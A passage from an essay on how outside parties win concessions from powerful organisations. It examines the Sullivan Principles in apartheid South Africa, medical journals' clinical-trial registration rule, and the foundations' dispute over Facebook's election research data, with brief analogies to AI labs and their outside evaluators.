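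An outsider bargaining with an AI lab could copy one feature of the Korean design by saving its most valuable reward until the lab has met the hardest demand. An evaluator might begin with limited tests in return for the right to publish, and endorse the lab's safety claims only after seeing the internal records that support them. If the lab stopped cooperating halfway, the evaluator would have done some work for the lab but would not have endorsed its claims.

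An evaluator whose funder can cut its budget, or whose board can overrule its staff, should also agree on the terms with that funder or board before offering anything to a lab. Kissinger promised the Soviet Union trade terms that Congress then changed, and Clinton's negotiators promised North Korea oil that Congress was slow to pay for.

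## The Sullivan Principles for companies in apartheid South Africa

Leon Sullivan, the pastor who wrote the best-known code of conduct for American companies in South Africa, had less leverage than Kissinger, who spoke for a government that controlled American trade. Sullivan controlled almost nothing that the companies wanted. He could set demands, but universities, pension funds and state governments decided whether to sell their shares as punishment when a company ignored those demands. Only the South African government could end apartheid, its system of racial segregation and white rule.

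### A code the companies helped to write

Sullivan led a Baptist church in Philadelphia and had experience putting pressure on businesses. In 1962, he and several hundred other clergymen launched a consumer boycott that led 300 local business owners to promise to hire unemployed black people, according to *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles* (Huber, 1984), a hostile paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation.

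General Motors (GM), under pressure to appoint black directors, invited him onto its board. At his first meeting, in May 1971, an Episcopal bishop proposed that the company leave South Africa. Sullivan sided with the bishop against GM's management, and the proposal won 1.29 per cent of the votes, as Seidman (2003), in *Monitoring Multinationals*, recounts. By 1975 he had not persuaded a single company to withdraw, according to The Harvard Crimson, so he asked for less. He invited the heads of GM, IBM and 17 other corporations to help him design a code, and in March 1977 twelve companies signed it. It had six principles:

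1. no racial segregation in eating, toilet and work facilities;
2. equal and fair employment practices for everyone;
3. equal pay for equal or comparable work;
4. training to prepare black and other non-white employees for supervisory, administrative, clerical and technical jobs;
5. more black and other non-white managers and supervisors;
6. better housing, transport, schooling, recreation and health care for employees outside work.

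The first version did not require companies to break South African law. It also left out trade unions, apparently because several important companies refused to accept a principle on them. A month after the launch, Union Carbide told Sullivan that it had taken down its "whites-only" signs, except one on a women's toilet in Johannesburg, and wanted to keep this quiet.

### Why investors needed grades

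In June 1976 police fired on protesting students in Soweto, a black township outside Johannesburg, and set off a national uprising. By the following spring, American students were occupying university buildings to demand that their universities sell shares in companies with South African operations. Many universities followed Harvard's milder policy of keeping only the shares of companies that could show they were promoting reform. They needed a way to identify those companies, and Seidman reports that Sullivan's code was the only one they could find.

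The signatories had planned to publish one combined report without individual companies' results. Investors could not have used it to decide which shares to sell. In 1978, Sullivan hired the consultancy Arthur D. Little, which came to publish an annual grade for each company. The signatories paid about $18,000 a month for this work.

To join, a company wrote to Sullivan and agreed to report annually. By 1985 it also paid between $1,200 and $8,400 a year, depending on its worldwide sales. Arthur D. Little explained its method in its ninth report (October 1985), reprinted in the North Carolina Legislative Research Commission's *State Investments with South African Investors* (1986). A company first had to pass nine basic requirements, including desegregated facilities, equal benefits, respect for black workers' right to join unions, and a lowest wage at least 30 per cent above the estimated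 subsistence level for a family of five or six. Outside accountants checked four figures, including total payroll and spending on education and community projects.

Companies that passed could earn up to 60 points for educating people outside the workforce, for training and promoting non-white employees, and for community development. Arthur D. Little then used the spread of scores to divide companies into three categories: "Making Good Progress", "Making Progress" and "Needs to Become More Active". Since it graded companies against each other, a company that did as much as the year before could still drop a category. In 1985 it graded 146 business units and put 36 in the top category, 88 in the middle and 22 in the bottom, which counted as failing.

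### What a bad grade cost

Connecticut passed the first state divestment law in 1982, which required its pension funds to sell shares in any company operating in South Africa without one of the top two Sullivan grades. By late 1986 about twenty states had some kind of divestment law or policy, and many of these depended on whether a company had signed the code or received a passing grade.

North Carolina had only considered a law, but the code still spread among the companies it invested in. In early 1985, nine of the 53 companies with South African business in the state's share fund had not signed. By the end of the year only one of 47 had not, and by October 1986 every such company the state held had signed. The treasurer was buying and selling shares throughout, so new signings explain only part of the change, but the commission noted that many companies that had once refused were now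 signatories.

Loctite, a maker of fasteners, changed its mind about the programme. Its general counsel told Huber that the compulsory fee was "low-grade blackmail", and the programme dropped the company in 1983. By October 1985 Loctite was back on the list, as was Simplicity Pattern, which had said its operation was too small to justify the cost. Dun & Bradstreet still refused to take part. Its head in South Africa said the company did not want a third party monitoring it, and in December 1985 the University of North Carolina at Greensboro ordered its fund manager to sell its Dun & Bradstreet shares.

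Sullivan had leverage because many investors used the same grades. A company could do without one university as a shareholder, but it could not satisfy a pension fund in Connecticut with a better grade from another rater. Activists demanded that companies leave South Africa, and complying with the code cost much less than leaving. Seidman argues that companies accepted stricter versions of the code only because activists kept rejecting it altogether.

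### From the workplace to apartheid itself

Sullivan expanded the principles in 1978, 1979, 1982 and 1984. The earlier expansions added audits of some of what companies reported and the right of black workers to form unions. The fourth, in November 1984, went beyond the workplace and called on companies to support "the ending of all apartheid laws", including those that restricted where black people could live and look for work. In the first year, Arthur D. Little gave companies extra credit for doing this but did not require it. It observed that signatories were now meeting requirements they "would not have tolerated when the program was initiated".

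In an April letter to Congressman George Crockett, Sullivan (1985) also asked Congress to make the principles mandatory, with strict monitoring and the loss of government contracts for companies that disobeyed. The Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986, which Congress passed over President Reagan's veto, imposed a nearly identical code on American companies with more than 25 employees in South Africa, but no penalty for breaking it.

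### What changed for black employees

By 1985 all but one of the 146 units reported desegregated facilities, and all but three met the minimum wage. Outside rural areas, the lowest-paid employees earned on average 56 per cent more than the subsistence estimate. The best evidence that the code itself raised pay comes from companies that had just joined, one of which had to give its lowest-paid workers a 25 per cent rise to meet the standard.

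Promotion was slower. Seidman reports that the share of supervisors at signatory companies who were black, Coloured (the official South African term for people of mixed race) or Asian rose from 3 to 16 per cent between 1977 and 1993. Black employees filled 26 per cent of supervisory vacancies in the 1984 report but 18 per cent in the 1985 report. Arthur D. Little thought the recession might have caused the fall.

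The companies' spending on community development roughly tripled in a year, to 25.6 million rand, although the weak rand inflated the value of dollar gifts. Another 14 million rand for education brought the total to about $20 million at the exchange rate of the time. Huber puts spending from 1977 to 1983 at $78 million, and The Christian Science Monitor's *US pullouts hurt anti-apartheid groups* reported in late 1986 that the total had reached $200 million. Seidman's figure of just over $15 million up to June 1985 must be too low, because the companies spent more than that in the last year alone.

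Seidman argues that managers learned to buy good grades. Many parent companies tied local managers' bonuses to the grade, and donations counted heavily towards it, so companies competed to pay for classrooms and ambulances without checking whether they helped. Sal Marzullo, the Mobil executive who chaired the signatories' group, complained about this and wanted points for qualified teachers as well as new classrooms. AI labs that want a better safety rating could similarly publish longer safety documents without making their models safer.

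A more basic weakness of the grading was that nobody asked the workers. Arthur D. Little relied on the companies' own answers, apart from the audited figures, and never consulted unions. Seidman writes that black unionists in the mid-1980s saw no difference between signatories and other multinationals, and usually answered questions about the Sullivan Principles with "The what?" Arthur D. Little maintained that signatories generally paid the highest starting wages, but the signatories were its clients, and it published no systematic comparison with other employers.

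*Diplomacy at Work* (2025), a summary of a historical dissertation, argues that black workers made a weak code useful by holding companies to their own promises. In late 1979, after Ford had signed the code, its entire African workforce in Port Elizabeth went on strike. The American car workers' union pressured Ford's headquarters, the American consul-general intervened, and Ford reinstated everyone. The strike probably mattered more than the code, but the code made Ford's conduct harder to defend in the United States.

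### What only the government could change

A company could desegregate its canteen, raise wages and promote people, but it could not give its employees the vote or repeal the laws on where they could live. Some changes inside the factory also depended on the state. *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible* (2023), a history of the period, describes how a government commission led South Africa, from 1979, to let black workers join registered unions and take skilled jobs. The commission also recommended ending the legal requirement for separate facilities at work. Some of the progress that companies reported became easier, or legal, because the government had its own reasons to reform.

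Companies could sometimes win exceptions. In the 1985 reporting year they negotiated with the authorities for 462 employees who wanted to live with their families in urban areas, and 343 got permission. Another 1,148 still had no right to live with their families near their work. One company threatened to withdraw its white trainees from a technical college unless their black, Coloured and Asian colleagues could attend too, and a minister agreed. This small-scale linkage worked because the minister could admit a few students to one college without changing the school system.

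The South African government would have lost its hold on power by ending apartheid, and American companies had little leverage to make it do so. The signatories that reported in 1985 employed 62,656 people in a country of about 30 million, and American companies accounted for 17 per cent of foreign investment. AI labs face a similar limit, because a lab can give evaluators access or delay its own model but, unlike a government, cannot make its competitors do the same.

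### The deadline and the call to leave

In May 1985 Sullivan said that if South Africa did not abolish apartheid within two years, he would call on all American companies to leave, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Sullivan Principles* (1986). That October he told the newspaper that he would also ask the United States for a total trade embargo. He had few means of enforcing this himself, so he looked for investors who could. By November 1986 he had commitments totalling $50 billion from managers of pension funds, school funds and other sources, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sullivan Warns Withdrawal of U.S. Firms in S. Africa Could Snowball*.

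The final deadline was 31 May 1987. Three days later, Sullivan asked the nearly 200 American companies still in South Africa to leave within nine months. He said that despite progress in the workplace, black South Africans still could not vote and "the main pillars of apartheid still remain". The Los Angeles Times article *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa* reported that a council of 104 chief executives from signatory companies rejected the call. Allan Murray of Mobil said they would "carry out the Sullivan Principles without Sullivan". The Reagan administration also opposed him.

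Some black South Africans also regretted Sullivan's decision, including Mangosuthu Buthelezi, chief minister of the KwaZulu homeland, who said so publicly, according to *Disinvestment*. Sullivan said he had set aside petitions from thousands of black workers because he was trying to help the millions living under apartheid, not only the few hundred thousand with jobs to lose (Michigan Citizen, 1987). The country's non-racial trade union movement, however, had backed full withdrawal since 1985, although its members would lose jobs.

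The counts below come from different sources and are not exactly comparable. The 1983 figure predates the removal of 30 signatories that year, and the 1985 figure includes three non-American companies.

| Date | Signatories | American companies in South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| March 1977 | 12 | about 350 |
| 1983 | 146 | about 350 |
| October 1984 | 128 | no figure |
| October 1985 | 181 | no figure |
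| Late 1986 | no figure | about 270 |
| June 1987 | more than 100 | nearly 200 |

More than 100 companies had sold their South African subsidiaries in the 18 months before Sullivan's call, so the call did not cause those exits. The deadline may have hastened some of them, but companies had many other reasons to leave, including the recession, the uprising, new American sanctions and the divestment laws. GM, which sold its operations in October 1986, had not made a profit there since 1982. Seidman's figure of 188 to 250 departures by late 1986 is hard to reconcile with the number of companies that remained.

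Companies that left South Africa often kept doing business there. GM and IBM sold their operations cheaply to local businessmen and went on supplying products and technology. Workers could also lose the gains they had made under the code. Reid Weedon, who ran the grading at Arthur D. Little, described a manager who had raised his company's grade from the lowest to the highest. The next day, its American parent announced that it had sold the business, and the new owners told him to stop running it as a charity.

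### What divestment did to prices and policy

Selling shares did little financial damage. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) studied announcements of pressure from legislators and shareholders and of companies' voluntary withdrawals. They found little discernible effect on the value of American banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets. They attribute this to the small size of the companies' South African business.

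This makes it puzzling that so many companies signed. They probably did so because it was a cheap way to avoid hostile shareholder meetings, worried questions from investors and, in some cities, the loss of public contracts. Signing required a fee of a few thousand dollars and some spending on schools. Even without a fall in its share price, a company had reason to sign, and the same pressures could eventually push it out of a country where it was barely making money.

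The effect on South African policy is harder to judge. By 1986 the government had abolished the pass laws, which controlled black people's movement, and the ban on interracial marriage, but most of the companies that left did so later. By 1990 the government had begun moving towards negotiations with its opponents, and in 1994 it held the first democratic election, after years of uprising, recession and foreign sanctions. Given the share-price study, divestment probably did little direct economic harm to South Africa. If it helped to end apartheid, it probably did so by making apartheid a political issue in the United States, where Congress, unlike universities, could impose sanctions.

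### Whether the code gave companies cover

An early critic, Elizabeth Schmidt, argued that the code might prolong apartheid by giving companies a reformist "camouflage". Critics of AI evaluators similarly say that evaluators lend labs their good name. In Sullivan's case, there is direct evidence for the charge. In February 1985 the endowment board of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill resolved that holding shares in signatories was "preferable to a policy of complete divestiture". A year earlier, Secretary of State George Shultz had urged companies to sign while Congress was considering a bill to make parts of the code law and ban new investment. Huber believed that the State Department hoped voluntary signing would make the bill unnecessary.

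Defenders of the code, including Weedon in The Harvard Crimson's *Official Says U.S. Should Stay in S. Africa* (1985), argued that investors who sold their shares gave up their influence. Weedon was right that an investor can sell only once, but companies took the threat of divestment seriously partly because some investors did sell. The better defence is that many institutions would otherwise have kept their shares and asked for nothing. North Carolina's treasurer estimated that full divestment would cost the state $612 million, and Chapel Hill's administrators warned that it would rule out about a third of the companies in the S&P 500. Such investors may have been unwilling to demand more than the code.

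Another defence is that Sullivan's years of cooperation gave more weight to his call for companies to leave South Africa. The June 1987 Los Angeles Times opinion article *Leon Sullivan's Call Strengthens the Anti-Apartheid Movement* argued that his standing in boardrooms would force companies and the State Department to reconsider. The immediate responses from both were discouraging, and Congress had already imposed sanctions the year before. His reversal did make it harder to use his name as a reason to stay, and his deadline had publicly committed him to changing his position if apartheid survived. But he had not secured a similar commitment from the companies, so after he left the programme, they could keep using the code and ignore his call to leave.

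## Medical journals that refused unregistered clinical trials

Drug companies wanted their trials published in the leading medical journals, so the journals' editors could put pressure on them directly, whereas Sullivan depended on investors to punish companies that ignored him. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which then had 11 member journals, announced that these journals would not publish a clinical trial unless its organisers had entered it in a public register by a set date in 2005.

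### How unfavourable trials disappeared

A clinical trial compares patients who receive a treatment with patients who receive something else, and chance affects the result. By the usual statistical standard, a drug that does nothing will look beneficial in about one trial in 40, so a company that runs 20 trials of it has roughly a 40 per cent chance of at least one apparent success. If the company publishes only that trial, doctors see only evidence that the drug works. A company can also publish selectively to make a mediocre drug look good or to hide a side effect.

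The ICMJE editors admitted in their announcement, *Clinical Trial Registration*, that journals were part of the problem. Editors, like researchers, were most enthusiastic about trials that showed a large effect, and less interested in those that were inconclusive or showed a new treatment to be worse. They added that results that threatened someone's financial interests were particularly likely to stay hidden.

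If researchers register every trial before it starts, everyone can see that it exists, even if the results are never published. A 1997 US law already required companies to register some trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions, and the National Library of Medicine opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000 to hold the records. But most registration was voluntary, and the editors said registers contained only a small proportion of trials.

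### What the editors demanded

Organisers of any trial that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 had to register it by the time enrolment began. They had until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way. The editors exempted early studies of a drug's toxicity or of how the body processes it. Their policy applied only to their own journals, which included the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, but they encouraged other journals to adopt it.

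Drug companies feared that registration would be burdensome and harm competition, according to Bhatt's *Registration of clinical trials* (2008). BioCentury's *Journals to require trial registration* (2004) reported that their American trade association was also about to launch its own trials database. The editors would accept only a register that was free to the public, open to anyone who wanted to register a trial, run by a non-profit organisation and able to check its entries. ClinicalTrials.gov was the only one they knew of at the time that qualified, so companies could not satisfy the rule with a database designed to suit themselves.

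In the spring of 2005, some companies were trying to comply without revealing much, entering "investigational drug" in the field for the drug's name. De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues responded for the committee that May in *Update on Trials Registration* (2005). They adopted a list of 20 items from the World Health Organization and warned that they would treat blank or uninformative fields as a failure to register. But they let each editor decide whether to accept unregistered exploratory trials, for which companies had the best case for secrecy.

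### Why companies complied

The demand had all the features that favour the outsider in the bargaining model. Companies placed a high value on publishing in the leading journals, because doctors and the panels that write treatment guidelines pay attention to them. The journals acted together, so a company refused by one could not turn to another, and a minor journal was a poor substitute. To comply, a company only had to fill in an online form. The threat was credible because leading journals reject most submissions and lose little by rejecting one more. Any editor or reader could check when a trial had been registered.

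The timing also mattered. A company had to register a trial before it knew the result, so to keep the option of publishing its successes, it had to register its future failures too. The editors therefore influenced even trials that nobody would ever submit to them. This is an encouraging example for outsiders who want to change conduct, although the change the editors asked for was small.

### Registrations before and after the deadline

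In *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) counted the records in the register, which they helped to run, about four months before the September deadline and again four weeks after it.

| | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 13,153 | 22,714 |
| Trials from US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Trials from companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
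| Trials from universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |
| Company trials outside the 1997 law | 77 | 1,348 |
| Organisations registering | 667 | 1,969 |

The total rose by 73 per cent in under five months, and all of the 20 largest drug companies by American sales were now registering trials. Scandals over the safety of the painkiller Vioxx and the antidepressant Paxil, and bills before Congress, were also pushing companies to register. But most of the increase came in the weeks around 13 September, a date that mattered only because the editors had chosen it. The rise in registrations of company trials that no American law covered is also hard to explain without the editors' policy.

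Part of the surge in registrations was a backlog. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* reports that academic researchers entered 112 trials in this Japanese register in September 2005, then fewer than 40 a month until May 2008. But ClinicalTrials.gov kept growing. It held 36,249 trials when *Issues in the registration of clinical trials* (Zarin, Ide and colleagues, 2007) reviewed it, and by September 2010 it was receiving about 330 new registrations a week.

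The records also became more informative. In May, Merck had left out the drug's name or serial number in 120 of its 132 trials, but by October it was missing from only one of 184. Companies were less forthcoming about the primary outcome, the main measure of whether a trial succeeds, such as deaths within 180 days. The editors required it but the register did not, and companies left it blank in 24 per cent of the 2,670 trials they registered between May and October. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224 trials, and Novartis for 8 of 239. Zarin and colleagues read 657 of the entries from the ten largest companies and found that only 31 per cent gave both a specific measure and a time for taking it.

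### Late registration and switched outcomes

A vague or late registry entry lets researchers choose their primary outcome after seeing the data. If a drug fails to reduce deaths but happens to reduce hospital visits, they can present the trial as a test of whether the drug reduces hospital visits.

*Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Mathieu and colleagues, 2009) examined 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology that leading general and specialist journals had published in 2008. Only 147 (45.5 per cent) had been registered before they ended and with a clear primary outcome, and 89 (27.6 per cent) had not been registered at all. Even among the 147, 46 (31 per cent) showed some discrepancy between the registered and published outcomes. The effect of the discrepancy could be judged in 23 of these, and in 19 it favoured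 a statistically significant result. Some of the trials had probably begun before the rule, and many of the journals were not ICMJE members.

Since then, unregistered trials have become rare in some samples, but many trials still change their primary outcomes. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect* (2019) found 4 unregistered trials among 559 (0.7 per cent), although researchers had registered another 92 (16.5 per cent) after finishing the study. Of 389 trials with a clear outcome registered in advance, 130 (33 per cent) changed at least one primary outcome. Newer audits of particular fields give similar figures. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) found major discrepancies in 76 of 285 trials in gastroenterology and hepatology (27 per cent). *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria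 intervention trials* (2024) found that 124 of 466 publications (27 per cent) reported primary outcomes that did not match the registered ones at all.

Some of these discrepancies are honest. The most common one in the gastroenterology audit was a change in when researchers measured the outcome, which can have an innocent cause. But authors rarely explain the discrepancies, and they gave a specific reason in only four of the malaria publications.

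Editors can confirm in seconds that a trial has a registration number. Comparing its outcomes with the register takes longer and requires judgement, and an editor who does it carefully may have to reject striking results that journals like to print. Even if editors don't check, other people can use the public register to find outcomes that were switched. ClinicalTrials.gov has kept every change to a record since June 2005 and made this archive public in October 2006, according to *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*.

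Enforcement was also weaker outside the original group. *Trial Registration Numbers Are Underreported in Biomedical Publications* found that, among trials published in November 2010, 38 of 39 reports in ICMJE member journals gave a registration number, compared with 95 of 190 in other journals that followed the committee's guidelines.

Researchers turned away by one journal can therefore usually publish in another. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (2026) followed 176 trials that researchers had submitted to *The BMJ*, by then a member journal, between 2019 and 2021 without registering them properly in advance. Most had been registered late, typically by about six months. *The BMJ* published only one of the 176, but 155 (88 per cent) eventually appeared somewhere, 96 of them in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's recommendations.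 Only 24 of the 155 papers disclosed the problem. Evaluation groups that adopt a shared standard such as AEF-1 could lose leverage in the same way if some of them only claim to follow it.

The rule may still be working despite this. The audit began with trials that had already broken it, so it cannot show how many researchers registered on time because of the rule. A large drug company that wants its trial in *The Lancet* also has more to lose from registering late than an academic who will settle for a minor journal.

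### The weaker rule on data sharing

In January 2016 the same committee, now with 14 member journals taking part, tried to use its leverage again. *Sharing Clinical Trial Data* (Taichman, Backus et al., 2016) proposed requiring authors to share the anonymised individual patient records behind their results within six months of publication, so that other researchers could check the analysis or combine data from several trials. If authors failed to share, editors could notify their funders, publish an expression of concern or, in certain cases, retract the paper.

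The committee weakened its proposal after asking for comments. Its final rule, announced in June 2017 in *Data Sharing Statements for Clinical Trials* (Taichman, Sahni and colleagues, 2017), required authors only to state whether they would share their data, and on what terms. The statement became compulsory for papers submitted from 1 July 2018, and trials that began enrolling from 1 January 2019 had to include a sharing plan in their registration. The committee printed four examples of acceptable statements, including one that said the data would not be available.

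The editors explained that many critics had raised valid concerns about feasibility, resources and risks to patients, and that the mechanisms for universal sharing did not yet exist. Registration had been much easier to demand because a working public register already existed in 2004 and took little effort to use. To share patient data, researchers have to remove identifying details, document the files, store them and handle requests. A rival may also publish a discovery from their data, or a critic may find a mistake in it.

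The timing also gave editors less leverage over data sharing than over registration. Researchers had to register a trial before a journal would consider their paper, but they could wait until six months after publication to share their data, when the journal could no longer withhold publication. The editors could still threaten to retract the paper, but retracting a sound trial would deprive doctors of valid evidence, so authors had reason to doubt that the editors would do it. American negotiators with North Korea avoided this weakness by withholding the key reactor components until inspectors had the answers they needed.

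Naudet and colleagues, in *Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing*, call the 2017 policy inadequate because a plan does not ensure that anyone shares data, and researchers often fail to carry out their plans. They want a stronger rule that all member and affiliated journals rigorously enforce. The committee's experience with its earlier rule makes its caution easier to defend. The editors conceded in 2017 that researchers still did not register every trial in advance, 12 years after the deadline, and a far more demanding rule would probably have met more evasion. The required data-sharing statement makes a refusal visible, and editors may consider it when they choose papers, but the policy asks for so little that a researcher can comply without changing anything.

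### What American law added

Journals cannot punish a company by refusing to publish results that it wants to hide. The registration rule could reveal that an unfavourable trial existed, but only a law or a funder could make the company report the trial's results.

Congress passed such a law in 2007. The law and a detailed 2016 rule require organisers of covered trials to register them within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and to post summary results within 12 months of the trial's main completion date, as *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains. The law covers many trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices, but not the earliest drug trials or studies of behavioural treatments. Most of the more than 500,000 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov by July 2024 fell outside it, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov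 in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

The law seems to have some effect. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined trials of one class of diabetes drugs. Organisers had posted results for 110 of the 124 completed trials that the law covered (89 per cent), but for only 177 of the other 687 (26 per cent). The law does not explain the whole gap, because it covers the kinds of trial that companies mostly run, and companies in this sample posted results more often than other organisers.

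Compliance is worse across all fields. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, estimated that 29.6 per cent of trials that were very likely covered by the law and past their deadline had no results on the site. On 30 March 2026, the FDA (2026) wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers reminding them of their duty.

The FDA can fine offenders for each day they fail to comply. The maximum, originally $10,000 a day, has risen with inflation to $14,724 for each study, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. The Center Square reported that by April 2026 the agency had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, and that none had led to a fine. When a campaign group petitioned for tougher enforcement, the agency agreed to make its preliminary notices public but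 refused to commit to fines, according to Pink Sheet's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. In October 2026 it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accuses companies of suppressing bad results. Wicks and Clissold, two lawyers who write about the agency, say in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (2026) that in their experience results usually go unreported because of missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible. If they are right, reminders may fix much of the problem cheaply. But a company that is deliberately hiding a failed trial is unlikely to respond to a reminder. The maximum fine is currently over $5 million a year for each trial, which could still be less than the sales the company would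 lose by publishing. The FDA has also given it little reason to expect a fine.

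## Foundations and Facebook's promised research data

In April 2018, seven American foundations agreed to fund independent research into Facebook's effect on elections, using data that Facebook promised to provide. When most of the data had still not arrived 16 months later, the foundations set a deadline and threatened to leave. Unlike the medical editors, who could refuse drug companies something the companies badly wanted, the foundations could refuse only grants to academics, and none of that money went to Facebook.

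### How academics could publish without permission

In 2014 a Cambridge University researcher, acting privately, used a psychological questionnaire on Facebook to collect data about the people who answered it and about their friends, who had not consented. Persily and Tucker recount in *The Challenges and Opportunities for Social Media Research* that the researcher passed data on at least 50 million people to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that worked with Donald Trump's campaign. When this became a scandal in March 2018, Facebook had a strong reason to invite independent study and an equally strong reason never to share user data with academics again.

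Within days, the political scientist Gary King of Harvard and the law professor Nathaniel Persily of Stanford were designing an arrangement with the company. King and Persily (2019) wrote in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* that companies let consultants see internal data but control what they publish, while outside academics publish freely but see very little. They proposed splitting the academics into two groups. Senior academics on a commission would sign confidentiality agreements, see whatever they needed inside Facebook, and give up the right to publish from it. They would then choose outside researchers, who would receive selected data and publish without the company's approval. If Facebook withheld something it had agreed to provide, the commission had to say so publicly. King and Persily founded an organisation called Social Science One to run the arrangement.

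Facebook wanted to show lawmakers that it was taking election interference seriously, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the plan to Congress. The company kept some control by appointing the two chairs jointly with the funders, approving the general topic, and reserving the right to block any project that threatened users' privacy, its trade secrets or its position in a lawsuit. King and Persily defended these rights, arguing that no company would take part without them.

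The foundations wanted to learn how disinformation spreads, and they paid for the research so that nobody could say Facebook had bought the results. They ranged politically from the Charles Koch Foundation to the Omidyar Network, and an eighth, the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, soon joined. They pooled their money and took no part in choosing projects, which protected the researchers' independence but left the funders with little influence except the power to stop paying. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, obtained a board seat with its grant to OpenAI.

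### Twenty months for two months' work

In July 2018 Social Science One invited proposals for research on a single dataset. It would list web links that people had shared on Facebook and show how many people, and what kinds of people, had seen and reacted to each one. King and Persily expected to have it ready in about two months.

They had assumed that the legal work was finished, but they spent most of the next 20 months negotiating with Facebook over privacy, King and Persily later explained in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*. Facebook's lawyers worried about the European Union's new data protection law and about a 2011 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator. The company sometimes argued that these rules barred researchers from analysing data about individuals even with their names removed. King and Persily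 thought this was wrong in law, but they conceded that Facebook, not they, was paying a $5 billion fine over Cambridge Analytica.

Some of the people involved suspected another motive. In BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Said It Would Give Detailed Data To Academics. They're Still Waiting*, one source said the company was afraid of what researchers might find. Joshua Tucker, a New York University political scientist who was waiting for the data, told the same reporter he did not think Facebook was stalling on purpose. The later release favours Tucker's view. Once the two sides had agreed on how to protect privacy, Facebook included figures on how many people had seen each link, which no internet company had given to academics before. A company mainly worried about embarrassing findings would have had good reason to leave those out.

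The method was differential privacy, which adds random noise to the figures so that the results look almost the same whether or not any one person's data are included. If the noise typically changes a count by 1,000, a researcher can still learn a lot about a link with a million views but almost nothing about one with 500. The noise also distorts ordinary statistical analysis, so King and colleagues had to develop new methods to correct for it.

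More than 60 researchers in 17 teams at 30 universities won access in April 2019, and by August the programme had selected 83 scholars. Some were using CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for tracking public posts, but many could not start the projects they had proposed.

### The funders' deadline

On 27 August 2019 the foundations wrote to the Social Science Research Council, the non-profit that handled their grants, and recommended closing the programme if Facebook did not deliver the promised data by 30 September. Nelson (2019), in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*, announced that the council would stop reviewing proposals immediately but would pay existing grants in full whatever happened. This was fair to the researchers, who had done nothing wrong, but it also meant Facebook would not be blamed for them losing their grants.

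Facebook and Social Science One replied jointly the same day. They thanked the foundations for their "initial support" and said they looked forward to continuing and expanding the work.

On 18 September, 12 days before the deadline, Social Science One announced a smaller dataset, which researchers came to call the "light" version. It counted public shares but not views. The Hewlett Foundation (2019) welcomed it on 1 October but said the funders would give the programme no further support. In December the European advisers to Social Science One, joined by King and Persily, said publicly that the light version was "extremely limited in scientific value" and called the situation untenable. Facebook released the full version on 13 February 2020.

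| | Promised in 2018 | September 2019 | February 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links covered | shared by at least 20 accounts, and publicly at least once | shared publicly more than 100 times | shared publicly more than 100 times |
| Number of links | about 2 million a week expected | about 32 million | about 38 million |
| Number of values | no figure | 544 million | more than 10 trillion |
| Number of people who saw each link | yes | no | yes, with noise |

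The promised figures come from The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Facebook Gives Researchers Too Little Data to Complete Project, Donor Says* (2019). The change in the first row matters because it removed links that circulated mainly in private or among small groups, where a lot of disinformation may spread.

### Whether the ultimatum worked

The light version's timing suggests that the deadline had some effect. But Facebook already had about 20 people working on the project, and the two sides had argued about privacy methods for over a year. The company could hardly have built the dataset in the three weeks after the letter. The threat probably sped up the release of a nearly finished dataset, and it may have encouraged Facebook to put out the light version on time.

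It is harder to credit the ultimatum with the full release, which came four and a half months after the deadline. By then the foundations had already said they were leaving, so they had no more funding to withhold. Bad publicity may have helped, since the advisers had protested only two months earlier and John Arnold, one of the donors, had complained publicly in December that researchers could learn little from the data. But King and Persily attribute the release to the agreement on differential privacy, and preparing it meant processing about a billion gigabytes of raw data. On this evidence, the ultimatum ended the funding but did little to speed up the release.

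In the bargaining model, q was high because the foundations meant what they said, but V was small. Facebook valued their good name but could continue without them. Facebook had put more than $11 million into the project by February 2020, according to *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research on social media's impact* (Nayak, 2020), a post on the company's research site. C, by contrast, included the risk of another fine from a regulator that had just imposed one of $5 billion.

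The Omidyar Network had been more careful than most funders. It made its $1.35 million conditional on progress milestones and never paid it, according to *Lessons learned and our continued pledge* (Drinkwater, 2020). This protected Omidyar's money but gave it little power over Facebook, because the milestones applied to Social Science One, which could not produce the data itself.

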